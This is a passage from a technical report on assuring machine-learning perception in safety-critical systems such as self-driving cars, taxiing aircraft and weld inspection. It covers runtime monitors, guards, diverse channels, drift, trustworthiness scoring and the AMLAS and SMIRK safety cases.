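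| Monitor | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Unfamiliar images | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Values inside the network | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the three kinds of monitor catch almost half the errors, and Dario and colleagues conclude that they complement each other. But the monitors also reject 41% of all images, and rejecting 41% at random would catch 41% of the errors. The network is therefore only slightly more reliable on the images they accept than on the full set. Only the monitor that uses the network's internal values does much better than chance, catching about 20% of the errors while rejecting 11% of the images.

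The monitor for unfamiliar images appears to perform better on deliberately degraded images. With light noise, it caught every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of the images. The researchers consider the availability of these systems too low for safety-critical use.

### From images to accidents

Counting errors image by image can also make a monitor look better than it is. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), a survey, describes a better test, in which researchers run the same scenarios with and without the monitor. Guerin and colleagues did this with a simulated car and a pedestrian who steps out from between parked vehicles. The monitor stopped the car if image contrast was too low or if a bounding box appeared suddenly. They ran 53 simulations with faults such as smoke, sun glare and missing pixels.

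| Measure | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in each image | 18.7% | 6.0% | 6.5% |
| Accidents and driving time | 7.5% | 7.5% | 80% |

The monitor caught three-quarters of the errors when measured by image, with false alarms on 6.5% of images, or about one in 15. In the full simulation, it prevented only half of the accidents. It also cut driving time by 80%, because a single alarm stopped the car for the rest of a 220-image run.

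A false alarm can also be dangerous. The same researchers tested a monitor for a drone making an emergency landing in a city. If the monitor rejects every landing zone, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. Rejecting a good zone can therefore make the landing less safe, and in some cases the monitor's safety gain was negative.

Engineers can include a monitor's measured performance in a reliability claim. Let *t* be the component's failure rate inside its design domain, *o* the share of inputs from outside it, and *d* the share of failures that the monitor detects. In a slightly more exact form than Kläs and colleagues give, the rate of undetected failures is at most:

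*t*(1 − *o*)(1 − *d*) + *o*

In the stop-sign example, the overall limit is 0.2% and *o* is 0.05%, so without a monitor *t* has to be below 0.15%. Suppose a monitor detects 85 of 200 missed signs. That is 42.5%, but a sample of 200 supports a claim of only 30% at the 99.99% confidence the engineers want. The limit on *t* then rises to 0.21%. If half of the out-of-scope inputs arise because the car has left Germany, and satellite positioning detects 99% of these, the limit on *t* rises to 0.25%. The calculation treats every failure the monitor detects as harmless, which is true only if the system can respond safely in time.

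### Trusting the guard instead of the component

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that engineers should put as little trust as possible in the learned component, because they cannot understand it well enough for strong assurance. A guard only has to check that the system is safe in the circumstances it actually meets. If the guard is simple and conventional, engineers can understand and verify it, and the assurance case for the whole system can depend on the guard even if the learned component is unreliable.

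They divide guarded systems into two classes. In an assuredly guarded system, the guard uses no machine learning for perception or action. Their example is an unmanned aircraft that must stay within a fixed block of airspace. A conventional navigation system tracks its position, and a conventional guidance system takes over if the aircraft reaches the boundary. No mistake the learned controller makes inside the boundary weakens the claim that the aircraft stays there. In an unassuredly guarded system, the guard itself depends on machine learning, usually for perception.

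Designers can sometimes move a system into the first class by changing its task. A driverless shuttle bus that shares the road has to recognise other vehicles and pedestrians, but one that runs on an isolated track does not need sophisticated perception.

### The difficulty of guarding perception

Checking a planned action is fairly easy if the car has an accurate list of what is around it. A car braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 17 metres to stop from 60 km/h, so conventional software can calculate that the car must brake for a pedestrian 20 metres ahead. But if the detector has missed the pedestrian, the same calculation will not trigger braking. Bloomfield and Rushby criticise several published safety layers for self-driving cars for checking the planned action against the same model of the world that the planner used.

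A guard can instead build its own, cruder picture of its surroundings, for example with radar and conventional software. Its response is then also crude, usually hard braking, and does not cover every hazard. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which existing automatic brakes were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but did nothing to prevent side collisions at junctions. Better perception would detect danger earlier and allow a gentler response, but it needs machine learning, so it lacks strong assurance.

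Combining several sensors does not remove the problem. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and classified her as a vehicle. Over the next few seconds, the lidar classification changed repeatedly between vehicle, bicycle, unknown and other. The software never correctly predicted her path, even though the sensors detected her throughout. Bloomfield and Rushby say that methods for combining sensors have since improved, but nobody knows how to provide assurance for them.

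They suggest layers of protection like those in a nuclear power station, where a control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within a safe range and a simple, strongly assured system shuts it down if the others fail. In a car, the middle layer could use machine learning to detect objects without identifying them. If the main system classified an object ahead as a cardboard box and would drive over it, a simple emergency brake would detect only that something was in the way and stop the car hard. The middle layer could change lanes before the brake had to act. If the brake would otherwise act once in 100 hours and the middle layer handles 90% of those cases, the brake acts once in 1,000 hours. Modest confidence in the middle layer is enough, because the safety claim still depends on the brake.

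A system can also have several simple guards, each for a narrow set of conditions. Radar with emergency braking might suit heavy traffic, while longer-range cameras with speed control might suit motorways. Another component then has to recognise which conditions apply, and it needs strong assurance too. Bloomfield and Rushby think this recognition task may be simple enough to do without machine learning.

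### Seeking assurance of the component itself

The opposing approach tries to justify trust in the learned component through careful training, analysis, testing and internal safeguards. Its advocates can argue that if no conventional guard can recognise a pedestrian reliably, engineers have to show that the network can. Bloomfield and Rushby call this approach the trustworthiness perspective and object that it often underestimates both the possible harm and the confidence needed to rule it out. But they accept that systems such as self-driving cars need both approaches, which they describe as two ends of a spectrum.

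*Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes a monitor that checks for the internal features a network's final calculation relies on. If those features are absent for a new image, the system discards the answer, even if the image looks normal and the network's reported confidence is high. Building the monitor requires identifying the features that matter for one task, but does not require a full explanation of the network.

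A full explanation is much harder to obtain. Bloomfield and Rushby note that researchers have begun to link learned concepts to particular clusters of artificial neurons, but they think this still falls some way short of the understanding that assurance requires.

### Why a second channel adds less than expected

Another way to avoid relying on one network is to add a second channel with a different design and different training data. If each channel fails once in 10,000 demands and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 100 million demands. But some cases are hard for any system. Suppose both channels fail only on the same hard 1% of cases. Each must then fail on 1 in 100 of those cases to have an overall rate of 1 in 10,000. Even if their failures are independent within the hard cases, the chance that both fail is:

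0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1 in 1,000,000

This is 100 times as often as the simple multiplication suggests. The more the failures concentrate in a few cases, the less the second channel helps:

| Share of cases that are hard | Each channel's failure rate on hard cases | Both fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1% | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1 million |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
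| 0.01% | Every time | 1 in 10,000 |

For two channels that find the same cases equally hard, the general formula is:

P(both fail) = *p*² + the variance of the failure probability across cases

Here *p* is each channel's average failure probability. The variance is zero only if every case is equally hard.

Bloomfield and Rushby say there is no feasible way to prove that diverse channels fail independently, and no strong reason to expect that they do. In one San Francisco accident, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian under a Cruise robotaxi, which dragged the person several metres. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set included such an event, so two networks trained on different data could both fail to recognise it. They still expect diverse channels to be more reliable than one, but it is difficult to show how much more reliable a particular pair is.

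Testing can reveal dependence more easily than it can establish independence. By the rule of 3 ÷ *p*, engineers need 300 million demands without a joint failure to support a joint failure rate of 1 in 100 million. But they can collect 300 failures of the first channel in about 3 million demands and check how the second channel did on the same cases. They would expect 0.03 joint failures if the channels failed independently and 3 in the example with 1% hard cases, so a single joint failure would be strong evidence against independence.

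### Safety performance indicators

Engineers can also use the technology behind guards to check less critical claims and look for early signs of trouble. The top claim for a self-driving car might be that it does not collide with pedestrians, and a supporting claim might be that it keeps at least one metre away from them. Passing a pedestrian at a distance of 80 centimetres causes no injury, but it violates the supporting claim. The rate of such violations, compared with a threshold, is a safety performance indicator.

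The one-metre buffer is a leading indicator, because violations can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. Lagging indicators, such as the crash rates of driverless cars, show how well the system has done so far. They measure harm more directly, but serious accidents are too rare to give quick feedback. For example, if the braking function meets its target of one harmful event per million hours, a fleet of 1,000 cars driving eight hours a day will have about one every four months.

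Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish between many violations by one car, which may mean that its sensors are dirty or faulty, and too many across the fleet, which suggest a fault in the design or the assurance case. Suppose the case assumes at most one violation in 1,000 encounters, and a car has seven in 2,000. At the assumed rate, the expected number is two, and the chance of seven or more is about 0.45%. In a fleet of 1,000 such cars, four or five would be expected to have seven or more by chance, so the car may not have a fault, but inspecting it is a sensible response. If the whole fleet has 2,400 violations in 2 million encounters instead of the expected 2,000, chance is a very unlikely explanation, even though the excess is only 20%.

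The car usually measures the buffer with the same perception system it uses to drive. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the car may pass within half a metre of them without recording a violation. An indicator based on this measurement can therefore improve when detection gets worse. To check it, engineers need an independent measurement, such as a second sensor or a random sample of recordings that people review.

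### Live confidence in a taxiing aircraft

Safety performance indicators are collected over many journeys, but a system can also update its confidence in a claim while it is running. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) does this for an unmanned aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network with more than two million parameters uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centreline, and a conventional controller then steers the aircraft. The claim is that the aircraft stays within 2 metres of the centreline, a limit based on what professional pilots considered acceptable.

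The researchers define an assurance measure as the probability that such a claim holds, given the information available. They obtain it from a dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities influence one another over time. The model calculates the probability that the aircraft's true position is in each of nine bands across the runway, using the previous position, the neural network's previous estimates, the current image and a monitor for unusual images. The researchers trained 280 decision trees to relate images to positions and built the whole model from about 37,000 simulated images.

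The assurance measure is the sum of the probabilities of the seven bands within 2 metres of the centreline. In one scenario it was about 95%. The model also predicts the aircraft's position over the next two seconds, in six steps of a third of a second, because the aircraft could leave the runway about two seconds after crossing the 2-metre limit. If the probability of being beyond the limit reaches 30%, the system treats the claim that the aircraft is within the limit as false and can slow or stop the aircraft. The researchers and their industrial partners chose 30% by engineering judgement, to keep the aircraft on the runway without stopping it too often.

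The researchers compared the model's verdicts with the true position in the simulator, under conditions that were not used to train the model or the neural networks. They did the same for two versions of the neural network, treating each version's distance estimate as correct.

| Network and conditions | Safe positions recognised by network | By model | Violations recognised by network | By model |
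|---|---|---|---|---|
| First network, clear, 07:30 | 85% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| First network, clear, 10:15 | 83% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| First network, overcast, 07:30 | 87% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Second network, overcast, 12:15 | 100% | 80% | 1% | 99% |
| Second network, clear, 11:45 | 100% | 98% | 20% | 80% |

The fourth row shows the largest benefit. Under cloud, the second network, trained only on clear weather, recognised 1% of the violations, while the model recognised 99%. But the model also treated 20% of safe positions as violations. If the aircraft were beyond the limit 1% of the time, only about 5% of the model's alarms would be correct. In the last row, the model still missed one violation in five.

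Asaadi and colleagues are "cautiously optimistic" about these results, and acknowledge that their validation was not exhaustive. All the data came from a simulator, and the paper does not report how many cases each percentage is based on. The model was also trained on images labelled with the true position, so in Bloomfield and Rushby's terms it could not serve as an assured guard without further evidence. The researchers accept that the model itself needs assurance, but argue that its simple structure makes it easier to assure than the neural network.

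Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose a similar live estimate for their self-parking car. Their Bayesian network combines readings of fog, light and rain with evidence about the detector's data and training to calculate the expected performance and the uncertainty around it.

### Detecting drift

A system can also get worse gradually as its surroundings change. Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, reviewed 136 academic and industry sources and distinguish three kinds of drift:

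- Data drift is a change in the inputs. A car may meet more rain after its owner moves to another region.
- Concept drift is a change in the relationship between inputs and right answers. If an accounts department redefines its spending categories, the same purchase order may belong in a different one.
- Label drift is a change in how often each answer occurs. A detector may start to report twice as many pedestrians per hour.

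A drop in accuracy would be a more direct warning, but engineers often can't measure it in service because they don't have the correct answers. Naveed and colleagues report that engineers so use data drift and label drift as stand-ins. To measure data drift, they can compare the current share of each operating condition with its share in the test data, using the same distance measure as for representativeness.

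The amount of drift in the inputs does not always show how much accuracy has changed. In the earlier rain example, when heavy rain rose from 5% to 30% of use, the miss rate rose from 0.6% to 3.1%. A move to a city with differently coloured buildings might change the images just as much without causing more misses. Concept drift can reduce accuracy while leaving the inputs unchanged. If the detector reports fewer pedestrians, there may be fewer people about, or it may be missing more of them.

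Engineers can settle the question by having people label a small random sample of recordings. Among 500 pedestrians, a miss rate of 0.6% would mean about 3 misses, and a rate of 3.1% about 15. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also recommends tracking how often guards and human operators intervene. A rising intervention rate can show that safety margins are shrinking even if nothing has failed yet.

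### Old evidence after retraining

The usual remedy for drift is to retrain the network on newer data, but the old version's failure-free tests may then count only partly, or not at all, as evidence for the new version.

Retraining also affects evidence about the monitors and guards. Guerin and colleagues stress that their measures apply only to one monitor with one component in one design domain. A retrained network makes different mistakes, so a monitor that caught most of the old ones may miss the new ones. For the braking function, the consequences might be:

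| Evidence | After the detector is retrained |
|---|---|
| Calibration error | Measure again |
| Safety gain of a monitor that uses the network's internal values | Refit the monitor and measure again |
| Radar's miss rate on pedestrians the detector misses | Measure again, because the detector now misses different people |
| Verification of the radar's conventional software | Still valid if the software and its requirements have not changed |
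| Visibility limit for the fog monitor | Review, because the new detector may cope better or worse with fog |

The third row is easy to overlook because the radar itself has not changed. However, the fault tree uses the radar's miss rate on the pedestrians that the detector fails to find. If retraining removes the easy misses and leaves only people whom neither sensor can detect, the detector improves but this miss rate rises.

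*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to track such dependencies. Labels on each claim in the assurance case record its evidence, any runtime monitor that checks it and the cost of producing the evidence again. A claim reopens if its monitor detects a violation or if confidence in the claim falls below a set level, such as 95%. After a change to the system, engineers classify the affected claims as valid, invalid or uncertain. They then replace the evidence for the invalid and uncertain claims, with priority based on cost and importance for safety.

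So far the researchers have built only the part that works before a system enters service, and demonstrated it on a design for a robot that inspects nuclear stores. Software automatically updates part of the assurance case when the results of a mathematical check change. Such checks can be quick to repeat for a controller that people designed. For a retrained detector, much of the missing evidence is new encounters with pedestrians, which take far longer to collect.

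## Combining indicators into one score

These measurements, such as miss rates, calibration errors, coverage percentages and hours between failures, are in different units. When a developer compares two designs, each is usually better on some measures. Confiance.ai, the French programme on trustworthy AI, set out to combine such measurements into one score. Delaborde (2022), of the French metrology laboratory LNE, presented the programme's plan for a hierarchy of attributes, rules for scoring them, an overall trustworthiness score and trials on industrial cases. Mattioli and colleagues took the method from multi-criteria decision aiding, a field that helps people choose between options when criteria conflict.

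### Four steps from attributes to a score

Engineers begin by arranging the attributes in a tree, with overall trustworthiness at the root. In Mattioli and colleagues' tree, the main branches are technology (including accuracy, robustness and safety), interaction with people, ethics, and the work of intermediaries such as auditors and certifiers. Awadid and colleagues use the term "macro-attribute" for an attribute that combines others.

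Some attributes fit in more than one branch. Explainability concerns both ethics and interaction, and Mattioli and colleagues admit that the programme's choice between them was arbitrary. But the choice can affect the score. If four main branches have equal weight and each divides that weight equally among its leaves, a leaf counts for 12.5% of the total in a branch of two leaves and 2.5% in a branch of ten.

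Next, engineers attach a metric to each leaf. For the braking function, the metrics could include the detector's miss rate and the share of test images for which slight blur doesn't change its output. Awadid and colleagues also allow an "expected proof" in place of a metric.

The third step converts every measure to a common scale, on which 0 means that the property is completely absent and 1 means that the system fully satisfies the criterion. The conversion for each measure is called a utility function. Finally, an aggregation function *F* combines the results:

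score = *F*(*u*₁(*x*₁), …, *u*ₙ(*x*ₙ))

Here *x*ᵢ is the measured value of attribute *i* and *u*ᵢ is its utility function. *F* must give 0 if every attribute scores 0 and 1 if every attribute scores 1, and it must never fall when an attribute improves. Averages and the minimum both meet these conditions, so engineers still have to choose between very different functions.

### Asking stakeholders for the scale

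The simplest conversion from an indicator to a score is linear. If a 10% miss rate scores 0 and a 1% miss rate scores 1, then a 5% miss rate scores 0.56. But stakeholders may see little benefit in going from 10% to 5% if they consider both unusable.

Mattioli and colleagues recommend a method called MACBETH (Measuring Attractiveness by a Categorical Based Evaluation Technique), which Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick introduced in the 1990s. People compare two levels at a time and describe the difference in attractiveness in words instead of numbers, choosing from none, very weak, weak, moderate, strong, very strong or extreme. Software then looks for a scale on which every stronger difference has a larger gap. If no such scale exists, the answers contradict each other and people have to revise them.

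These invented answers show how it works:

| Improvement in miss rate | Judgement | Gap on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| From 10% to 5% | Weak | 2 points |
| From 5% to 2% | Strong | 4 points |
| From 2% to 1% | Moderate | 3 points |

The gaps add up to 9 points, and dividing by 9 gives scores of 0 for a miss rate of 10%, 0.22 for 5%, 0.67 for 2% and 1 for 1%. Other gaps would fit the same answers, so the stakeholders review the proposed scale and adjust it. The final scale represents their preferences, so a different group could give the same detector a different score.

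### The weighted sum and the Choquet integral

The most common aggregation function is the weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. It assumes that the value of improving one attribute does not depend on the others. If robustness has a weight of 0.5, raising it by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the total whether the detector finds nearly every pedestrian or hardly any. Mattioli and colleagues consider this assumption a major limitation because criteria often interact, and they propose the Choquet integral instead.

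The Choquet integral assigns a value, μ, to each attribute and to every group of attributes. Stakeholders can find the value of effectiveness alone by judging an imaginary system that scores 1 on effectiveness and 0 on everything else. *NN-based Hierarchical Choquet Integrals* (Sebag, 2022) describes two attributes as having synergy if they are worth more together than the sum of their separate values.

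To calculate the score, engineers sort the attributes from lowest to highest. They then multiply each step up by the value of the group of attributes that reach that level:

score = Σ (*a*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ₋₁) × μ(attributes that score at least *a*ᵢ), with *a*₀ = 0

Suppose a detector scores 0.9 on effectiveness and 0.3 on robustness, and each attribute alone is worth only 0.2. Both attributes reach 0.3, so that part counts in full. Only effectiveness covers the remaining 0.6, which counts at a fifth of its value:

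0.3 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.42

A weighted sum with equal weights gives 0.6. The table compares the two functions, and the minimum, for four detectors.

| Effectiveness | Robustness | Weighted sum | Choquet integral | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.00 |

The weighted sum ranks the first two detectors equally, while the Choquet integral prefers the balanced one.

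The Choquet integral can also correct for overlap. Blur and noise tests may measure much the same weakness, so stakeholders could give each test alone a weight of 0.8. Scores of 0.9 and 0.3 on the two tests would then combine to 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.78. *Aggregation of data quality metrics* proposes using the Choquet integral to combine measures of data quality.

This flexibility requires many more judgements. With six attributes, 62 groups need a value, not counting the empty group and the full set, whereas a weighted sum needs only five independent weights. Sebag describes a hierarchical version that applies the integral at each node of a tree. If the six attributes form three pairs, the number of values falls to 12. The scales must also be comparable, because the calculation begins by sorting the scores. A 0.3 for robustness must represent the same degree of satisfaction as a 0.3 for effectiveness.

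### When one attribute pays for another

The main objection to a single score is that a good result on one attribute can compensate for a dangerous result on another. A detector that finds almost everyone in clear images but fails in low sun could get the same weighted sum as one that performs acceptably in both. The Choquet integral reduces this compensation but does not remove it. In the table, the detector with perfect effectiveness and a robustness of 0.5 ties with the balanced detector, so if the lowest safe robustness were 0.55, an unsafe design would score the same as a safe one.

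One remedy is to set minimum thresholds that no other attribute can offset. Engineers would first reject any detector without evidence that it meets the limit of 1 miss in 100,000 encounters, then score only the rest. The threshold should apply to the measured miss rate, with its confidence limit, because a threshold on the converted score would depend on the stakeholders' scale. The threshold must also come from the hazard analysis, not the scoring method.

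Engineers can use a veto rule, for example that no design can rank above another whose robustness is more than 0.2 higher. The detector with scores of 0.9 and 0.3 could then never rank above the balanced one, whatever the weights. But this rule only compares designs with each other, so it would not reject either of two equally unsafe designs.

Developers can also restrict the score to choosing between designs that are already acceptable. A poor choice then means deploying a worse product, but not an unsafe one. The ranking still depends on the weights. With a weighted sum, the first detector in the table ranks above the second if effectiveness has a weight above 0.5 and below the second if the weight is lower. Developers should therefore report the range of weights over which their preferred design ranks first.

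Mattioli and colleagues also show the separate scores on a radar chart with one axis for each attribute. The chart keeps a weak attribute visible but does not show how attributes interact.

### What the programme has published since

In 2023 Mattioli and colleagues described aggregation as "work in progress". The programme's next proposal was to use tropical algebra, which Mattioli, Gonzalez and colleagues (2024) illustrated with robustness, uncertainty and monitoring in *Leveraging Tropical Algebra to Assess Trustworthy AI*. Tropical algebra replaces addition with taking the larger of two numbers (or the smaller, in another version) and replaces multiplication with ordinary addition. In the version that takes the smaller number, an effectiveness score of 0.9 and a robustness score of 0.3 "add" to 0.3, so high effectiveness cannot make up for low robustness.

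The next year, *Introducing RUM* (Gonzalez, Cantat and Pasini, 2025) announced a set of trust metrics for the whole life of a component, "many of them being of non-aggregative nature". This suggests that some of the programme's researchers no longer expect every measure to fit into one total. But Thales' *End-to-End Trustworthy AI Engineering Lifecycle for Critical Systems* (2026) still presents an aggregation methodology as part of the Confiance.ai approach.

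The programme's methods passed to a non-profit association founded in Brussels in September 2025. According to the European Trustworthy AI Association's *Empowering European Industry with Trustworthy AI engineering* (2025), they include more than 130 guidelines and 50 engineering tools, which the programme applied to about a dozen industrial cases. In one of these cases, described in IRT SystemX's *Confiance.ai reveals its tool-based methods*, Thales used the recommended attributes and scores to evaluate an object detector for aerial images. The most detailed public example is a competition to inspect welds for Renault.

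### Scoring weld inspection at Renault

At Renault, a person checks the welds on car bodies because a defect can endanger the car's users. The company wanted a component that would pre-check photographs of the welds to reduce manual inspections. The 2025 *Industrial and Trustworthy AI Challenge* gave competitors 22,851 images, only 500 of which showed defective welds. A component could classify each image as "defective", "sound" or "unknown", and an operator would examine the unknowns.

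The *ML-Trustworthy Evaluation Protocol* assigns a cost to each outcome:

| | Answers "defective" | Answers "sound" | Answers "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective weld | 26.4 | 3,000 | 41 |
| Sound weld | 30 | 0.4 | 20 |

From these costs, engineers can work out when each answer is cheapest. If *p* is the probability that a weld is defective, "sound" costs 3,000*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) on average and "unknown" costs 41*p* + 20(1 − *p*). The two are equal at *p* = 0.66%, so the component should answer "sound" only when *p* is below that. By the same method, it should answer "defective" when *p* is above 41% and "unknown" between the two thresholds.

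A component that labelled every image "sound" would be right on 97.8% of them but would cost more than three times as much as sending every image to the operator.

Cost is only one part of the final score, however. The organisers converted all the measures to a scale from 0 to 1, combined them into six attributes and took a weighted mean:

| Attribute | Weight | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | 0.30 | Cost, F1 and speed |
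| Robustness | 0.25 | F1 under blur, rotation, shifts and changes in brightness |
| Monitoring | 0.20 | Detection of images too poor to judge |
| Uncertainty | 0.15 | Calibration, and the effect of using probabilities on cost |
| Generalisation | 0.05 | Cost and F1 on new types of weld |
| Drift | 0.05 | Cost and detection of poor images as conditions worsen |

Before taking the mean, they stretched each attribute's scale around set thresholds. With invented thresholds, a raw value of 0.6 might become 0.1 and a raw value of 0.9 might become 0.9. The range between those raw values accounts for 80% of the attribute's points, so falling below a threshold lowers its score sharply. But no attribute can lower the total by more than its weight. A component with full marks on the first four attributes and zero on generalisation and drift would still score 90 out of 100.

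The organisers therefore used the kind of function that Mattioli and colleagues had criticised for assuming independence. The attributes overlap, because the drift test repeats parts of the performance and monitoring tests on images that gradually get worse. F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, whereas the cost table sets the cost of a missed defect at 100 times that of a false alarm. Before the stretching, F1 makes up 60% of the main performance score and all of the robustness score, so it accounts for about 43 points out of 100.

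The European Trustworthy AI Association reports that the score rose from 30 to 85 over more than 1,000 submissions. This shows that competitors could improve the measured attributes together, but the size of the gain is hard to interpret. IRT SystemX's *Terms & Conditions* allowed competitors to make up to five submissions a day and see their scores, so they could tune their components to the validation images. The organisers also adjusted the formula in June, during the main phase of the competition, which could account for part of the rise unless they rescored the earlier submissions.

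*Trustworthy Abnormality Detection from Welding Images* uses a method that directly minimises the expected cost of mistakes and answers "uncertain" when confidence is low. On a real weld-inspection data set, the method consistently avoided catastrophic failures, though it was not the best in every setting. Cost gives misses, false alarms and manual checks a common unit, but someone still has to decide how much a missed defect costs.

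### Why a score of 0.8 is not a failure rate

A score of 0.8 is a degree of satisfaction on a scale that people chose. It does not mean "works 80% of the time" or "fails 20% of the time". The organisers of the weld competition set their scale so that a component with about 3% errors would score around 90 on most attributes. They could have set it so that the same component, with the same answers, scored 50.

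Two systems with the same score can also fail at different rates. On the MACBETH scale above, a detector with a 1% miss rate scores 1 on effectiveness. If its robustness is 0.6, its equally weighted total is 0.8. Another detector has the same total with a robustness of 1 and an effectiveness of 0.6, which corresponds to a miss rate of about 2.5%. Both miss rates are at least 1,000 times the limit of 1 in 100,000 derived for the braking function. A total of 1 would not show that a detector met this limit, because a 1% miss rate is enough for the maximum effectiveness score.

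A failure rate also needs a unit of exposure, such as an hour, a mile or an encounter. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Lefebvre Renard, Lébé and colleagues, 2026) gives hourly limits for railway functions by safety integrity level. Functions at level 1, the least strict, must average fewer than one hazardous failure per 100,000 hours, and those at level 4 fewer than one per 100 million hours. The paper contrasts these limits with the 80% to 99% accuracy that AI models typically aim for.

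Converting accuracy into an hourly failure rate requires knowing how many decisions the component makes per hour and what fraction of its mistakes are hazardous. If a component with 99% accuracy made one decision an hour and every mistake were hazardous, it would fail once in 100 hours on average. That rate is 1,000 times the level 1 limit and a million times the level 4 limit. A trustworthiness score cannot be converted this way because it combines the error rate with attributes such as explainability and data quality.

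## Building the assurance case and judging confidence in it

An assurance case keeps each indicator's result separate, links it to a particular claim and states what else must be true for the result to support that claim. Reviewers must then judge how much confidence the whole argument deserves, and researchers disagree about whether calculating that confidence is useful or even possible.

### From a test result to a claim about the system

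Suppose the detector in the braking example misses nobody in 300,000 test encounters. The argument from this result to a claim about the car has three levels, and each needs its own side claims:

| Level | Statement | Side claims |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The detector missed nobody in 300,000 encounters | The labels are correct, and nobody left out awkward cases |
| Component claim | With 95% confidence, it misses at most 1 pedestrian in 100,000 encounters | The encounters are independent, come at random from the operational profile and played no part in training. The network in the car is the one the engineers tested |
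| System claim | Undetected pedestrians lead to at most one harmful event per million hours | The car has at most 10 such encounters an hour. The radar misses at most 1 in 100 of the pedestrians that the detector misses |

If a side claim is only partly true, the requirement on the test may have to change. In the stop-sign example from Kläs and colleagues, a component had to miss fewer than 149 of 100,000 signs to support a miss-rate limit of 0.2%. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, the researchers cautiously assume that every wrong label hides a real miss, which uses up half of the 0.2%. The test then has to support a limit of 0.1%, so the component must miss fewer than 64 signs. If 0.2% of the labels were wrong, no test result could support the claim.

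Kläs and colleagues also divide the case into two branches. In one, developers argue that the component meets its numerical target, and in the other, that they have removed faults as far as is reasonably practicable. Both are necessary because a target can be lenient. A warning system that misses many hazards may still be better than none, but its developers should fix any fault they easily can. Evidence of careful design belongs only in the second branch because it does not show how often the remaining faults will cause failures.

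### The six stages of AMLAS

The best-known method for building such a case is Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), from the University of York. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. Each stage has a template for part of the argument, and developers fill in the template with their own evidence. The templates are diagrams in Goal Structuring Notation, which links claims ("goals") to the reasoning and evidence behind them.

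| Stage | What developers do | What they must justify |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Assign system safety requirements to the component | The component's part in the system's hazards |
| 2. Requirements | Turn these into measurable limits on performance and robustness | The limits preserve the intent of the original requirements |
| 3. Data | Collect separate sets for development, internal testing and verification | The data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced |
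| 4. Learning | Train a model and test it internally | The type of model and its settings suit the requirements |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data its developers have not seen, or prove properties of it | The verification is independent, and the test platform resembles the real one |
| 6. Deployment | Install the model, test the whole system and monitor the assumptions | The system stays safe when the model makes mistakes |

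Developers repeat stages when necessary. A failed verification test may send them back to collect more data or even to change the requirements.

The guidance gives examples of how much the data can matter. In one study of retinal images, a model's errors fell by 30% when researchers changed only the labels. They replaced the majority vote of three specialists with labels from the same specialists after they had resolved their disagreements. In another case, 93.6% of the patients in the training data for a kidney-failure model were men.

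AMLAS leaves two important claims for others to support. It assumes that the system safety requirements are correct, because these belong to the safety case for the whole system. It also requires evidence that the test platform resembles the real one but gives no template for that part of the argument.

### SMIRK, a complete public case

Companies rarely publish their safety cases. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) followed AMLAS to build a safety case for an emergency-braking demonstrator, and released the whole case with the software and data.

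SMIRK runs only in a simulator. When its radar finds an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a neural network with about 7.5 million parameters checks the camera image for a pedestrian. SMIRK brakes only if the radar detects the object and the network recognises it as a pedestrian, so the radar is not a backup, unlike the radar in the report's main braking example.

The design domain is deliberately easy. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a rural road, in clear daylight with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who is always upright.

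A guard called the safety cage then checks whether the image resembles the training data. It compresses and reconstructs the image with an autoencoder. The reconstruction error is usually larger for images unlike the training data, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar object. In that case, the safety cage cancels the braking and leaves the driver in control. This is meant to prevent "ghost braking" for things that are not pedestrians. The researchers judged that a driver can brake for a pedestrian the system misses but has no chance of counteracting an unwanted emergency stop.

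Engineers who had not developed the network tested it on 208,884 images. The table gives the results for the first four performance requirements, with and without the guard.

| Requirement | Limit | Network alone | Network with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
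| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% as written, 3% as tested | 0.13% | 2.3% |

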